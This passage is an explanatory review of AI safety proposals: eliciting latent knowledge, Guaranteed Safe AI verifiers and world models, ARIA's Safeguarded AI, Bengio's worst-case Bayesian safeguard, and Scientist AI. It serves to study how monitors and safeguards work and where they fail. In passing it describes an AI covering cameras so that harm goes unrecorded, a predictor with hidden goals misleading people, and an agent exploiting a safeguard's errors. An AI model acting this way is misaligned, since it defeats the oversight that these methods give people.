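The model may contain the information that the person lacks. To predict what a covered camera will show, it may have to represent the cover. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report such *latent knowledge*. One method is to train a "reporter" to answer questions like "Is the diamond in the vault?", using scenes where people know the answer. But a reporter that translates what the model represents into words would do no better on those scenes than one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and people can't supply correct labels for those cases.

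The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which examines why the model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. If the model normally predicts this because there is a diamond on the stand, a prediction made for a different reason should be flagged. This might catch a fake diamond even if nobody had thought of fakes, but the center presents the approach as research in progress.

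In both approaches, people still judge predicted outcomes, but they are told what the pictures leave out, to reduce their judgment error. Neither approach would help if the model were wrong about how strong the door is.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would have people judge rules instead of films. Their framework has three parts:

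- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The specification for the hospital's delivery robot might require the probability of injuring someone to stay below one in a million per delivery. Nobody then has to watch a simulated delivery and decide whether it looks safe. A specification can also refer to things that no camera shows, so the vault's owner could require the diamond itself to stay where it is. This solves the problem of the covered cameras only if the world model represents the diamond's location correctly.

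Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. A pool of human judges relying on intuition is at level 1, and a specification that covers everything people might want in every context is at level 7. Their scale for world models runs from 0 to 5, and a learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Human ratings of generated video, such as those used to test robots, would therefore score near the bottom of both scales.

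### What a proof establishes if the model is wrong

A proof shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. If the real hospital's lobby floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will meet the specification in the real hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Such an attack can succeed even if the software would behave exactly as proved on an ideal machine.

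They give a simple formula for the remaining risk. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 1,000, the formula gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. With ε at one in a million, it gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps. The formula is cautious because it counts every mistake in the model as a possible violation.

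The value of ε has to come from evidence about the real world, because the proof doesn't supply it. To support a risk of one in a million over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion independent steps without an error. A very small risk in the verifier's output therefore means little without equally strong evidence for the world model. Ord and colleagues made a similar argument about reports on rare catastrophes.

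### How the guarantee could survive a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a set or distribution of models rather than expecting a single perfect one. Each model should be *conservative*, meaning that it allows for more than is likely to happen. For example, a model can allow any movement a visitor could make instead of predicting where the visitor will walk. The verifier then has to prove that the robot is safe for all of those movements.

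This makes the guarantee less dependent on accurate predictions, but it can rule out useful behaviour. Suppose a visitor may run in any direction at 3 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to stop. The visitor can cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot would have to stop whenever anyone came that close, and it could never pass anyone in a corridor 2 metres wide.

The system can also check its world model against observations while it runs. If they contradict the model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup is needed because switching off can itself be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car on a motorway. Engineers can also approve the AI for a short period and verify it again before extending it, which keeps n small. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that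 agents keep improving a verifiable model as they act, and use it to detect and correct departures from the specification.

Monitoring works only if the mistake becomes visible before the harm is done. People can notice that a robot brakes more slowly than predicted during its first few stops, but they can't notice a problem from the covered cameras, which show exactly what the model predicted.

### Objections to guaranteed safety

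One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible.

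That last argument may show that accurate models can exist, but not that people could understand them. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. Knowing the laws of physics would not be enough either, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells.

The specification is also hard to write. "Harm" has no sharp boundary, and if an AI optimises for a measurable substitute, that substitute may stop tracking harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but point out that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. They see an advantage in a written specification that regulators and the public can debate.

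People in this framework judge the specification, the assumptions behind the world model and the level of risk they will accept. The framework mainly addresses simulator error, by requiring a statement of where the model might be wrong and a proof that the AI is safe across that range. Writing rules in advance may also prevent some judgment errors, such as approving a plan because its film looks good. But if people leave an important harm out of the specification, the verifier will approve plans that cause it.

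### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop this approach. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, has since taken over. Its plan in early 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

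In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It had set aside £18 million to adapt AI models to its work. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that general-purpose AI advanced so quickly that the money would do more good elsewhere. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and put the money into mathematical tools that AI agents can use to build models and prove things about them. By May 2026 the programme had allocated all its funding for tools but not all its funding for applications. It is due to end in late 2027.

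The method suits cybersecurity because software has exact rules, so a world model of it can be much more accurate than a model of hospital visitors. Ammann cites an earlier US military programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. She also wants to apply the tools to fields like epidemiology and climate science, where the causes are uncertain. She suggests that verification in these fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, but a consistent model of an epidemic could still predict the wrong number of deaths.

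Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the proving, so that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. People would audit these with tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. One of the programme's open questions is how far AI agents will remain reliable and steerable enough to help with this work.

### Keeping several theories of the world

A verifier that relies on one world model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping many theories of the world and judging an action by the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. They compare this to a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is true. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right, but if the committee acts on its highest estimate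 of harm, it will never underestimate the true probability.

Members with absurd theories shouldn't have a veto, so each theory gets a weight. This is its *posterior probability*, which is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Suppose the delivery robot proposes to cross the hospital lobby during visiting hours, and the hospital accepts at most a 3% chance of bumping into someone:

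| Theory | Weight | Chance of a bump |
|---|---|---|
| A: The robot nearly always stops in time | 70% | 0.1% |
| B: The robot misses people who step out from behind pillars | 25% | 2% |
| C: The robot brakes badly on the polished floor | 5% | 30% |

The weighted average risk is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.07%, so a system that averages the theories allows the trip. A system that uses only the worst case blocks it, because the risk is 30% under theory C.

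The result depends on which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank them by weight and keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, theory C has less than the 10% weight it needs, so they would exclude it and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.04, they would keep it and the bound is 30%.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the bound at any time, provided that

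α < δ × (the true theory's weight before any data)

If all three theories start with equal weights, α = 0.04 gives a guarantee of about 88%, and α = 0.1 gives about 70%. A guarantee of 99% requires α below 0.0033, so even a theory with a weight of 0.4% could block the trip.

New evidence can settle the disagreement. Suppose the hospital sends the robot through the lobby ten times with dummies in place of visitors, and it never hits one. The probability of ten clean runs is 99% under theory A, 82% under B and 2.8% under C. The weights become 77%, 23% and 0.16%, so with α = 0.04 theory C is excluded, the bound falls to 2% and the robot is allowed to go. If the hospital had used real visitors and theory C had been true, the robot would have had a 97% chance of hitting at least one of them.

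In this method, people decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. The method addresses simulator error, as the pessimism in Sim-OPRL does, but it is stricter because a single plausible theory can block an action.

### When no theory is close to the truth

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. Suppose the opening and closing of the lobby's glass doors confuses the robot's sensors, so that it has a 50% chance of bumping into someone during visiting hours. None of the three theories includes the effect of the doors, which were locked open during the tests with dummies. The bound after those tests is 2%, when it should be at least 50%.

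Further tests under the same conditions make the bound worse. After about 112 clean runs, theory B also drops out and the bound falls to 0.1%, while the real risk is still 50%. Bengio and colleagues note that with enough independent data, the weight moves to the listed theories whose predictions about the data are closest to the truth. Those theories may still be badly wrong about harm in situations the data don't cover.

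A false theory can protect people by accident. Before the tests, theory C blocked the trip because it predicted a floor problem that didn't exist. The tests correctly refuted the theory, and the robot then made the trip and ran into a danger that nobody had listed.

### When too many theories count

Adding more theories makes it more likely that one of them includes the doors. But if a million theories start with equal weights, a 99% guarantee requires α to be below one in 100 million. A theory with almost no support could then block the trip, and some theory on such a long list will probably predict disaster for any useful action.

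Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simple game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and each option's average reward depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was treated as a theory. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game "exploded" and ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with the agent's safety.

Over 10,000 games, a small α made the safeguard reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the results don't show what happens when it is missing.

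Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk enough. Even a safeguard that used the true probabilities let many agents explode when it allowed a risk of up to 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list avoiding excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The calculations would also take a lot of computation for realistic theories. If a neural network approximates them, the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes, which would be another case of model exploitation.

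### Real harm and recorded harm

The same paper describes a statistical version of the diamond problem. Under one theory, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and under another it means that the monitoring system has recorded harm. As long as the monitoring works, both theories predict the same records, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

Suppose each theory has a weight of 50%, and the vault's AI proposes to cover the cameras. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the probability of harm is 100% under that theory and 0.1% under the second. The average is about 50%, and the worst case is 100%. A system that uses the worst case would block the plan before the AI could tamper with the cameras.

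This is one way keeping several theories could reduce judgment error as well as simulator error. But it has to work the first time. If the AI covers the cameras and the thief takes the diamond, the records will show no harm, and the second theory will gain weight because it predicted those records correctly.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, build on the idea of many theories in a proposal called Scientist AI. It would be a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories of how the world works, and another answers questions by averaging over them. People could use it for research or as a safeguard on a separate AI agent, in three steps:

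1. The Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a limit, it blocks the action.

The interpretations matter because people often write ambiguous rules. Suppose the rule is "Don't put patients at risk" and the agent wants to delay a medicine delivery by an hour. The rule may forbid only injuries, or it may forbid any delay to treatment. The Scientist AI would take both readings into account, so a person who wrote the rule carelessly would have some protection. Like a broad set of theories, a broad set of readings could block many harmless actions.

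Averaging predictions over theories of the world is less strict than using the worst-case theory. In the lobby example, the average of 2.07% is within the hospital's limit even though theory C has not yet been ruled out. Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain.

They admit that the system could miss good theories. They compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which shows the height of the ground underfoot but not where the next peak is. Giving the system all existing scientific theories would ensure that it doesn't overlook one that people have already proposed, but it would still miss the glass doors if nobody had thought of them.

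Simpler theories start with more weight. A theory that takes ten more bits to describe than a rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this weighting will suppress theories containing hidden goals. But it also counts against a long but correct theory of an unusual hazard, until there is enough evidence to make up for the theory's length.

Scientist AI is also meant to solve the diamond problem. When someone writes a statement, the system should treat the writing as an event to explain and the statement's truth as one possible cause. It should treat pictures the same way. If a photograph covers the camera, a diamond appears on screen whether or not a real one is there, so the picture is not evidence and the probability that the diamond is in the vault should stay at 40% in the example above. Bengio and colleagues expect that a preference for simple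 causal explanations will keep facts separate from claims about them, but they support this with arguments rather than experimental results.

With this safeguard, people judge what the rules should be and how much risk is acceptable, and don't have to evaluate each predicted future. Keeping several theories addresses simulator error caused by overconfidence. Considering several readings of a rule and separating facts from appearances addresses judgment error.

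### An honest predictor can still be wrong

A predictor with goals of its own could deliberately mislead people, for instance by predicting that a dangerous plan is safe. *LawZero*, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to prevent this. Its main theoretical result so far is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the argument.

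Training would never reward the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers, a property called *consequence invariance*. MONA similarly stops an agent from learning to influence later rewards. Training would also label human writing as claims, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The predictor would have to coordinate many dishonest answers to do serious harm, and nothing in its training would encourage that.

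The result covers only errors that come from hidden goals. LawZero says the result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. An honest predictor could still approve the robot's trip if it had never encountered the lobby's glass doors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

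LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.
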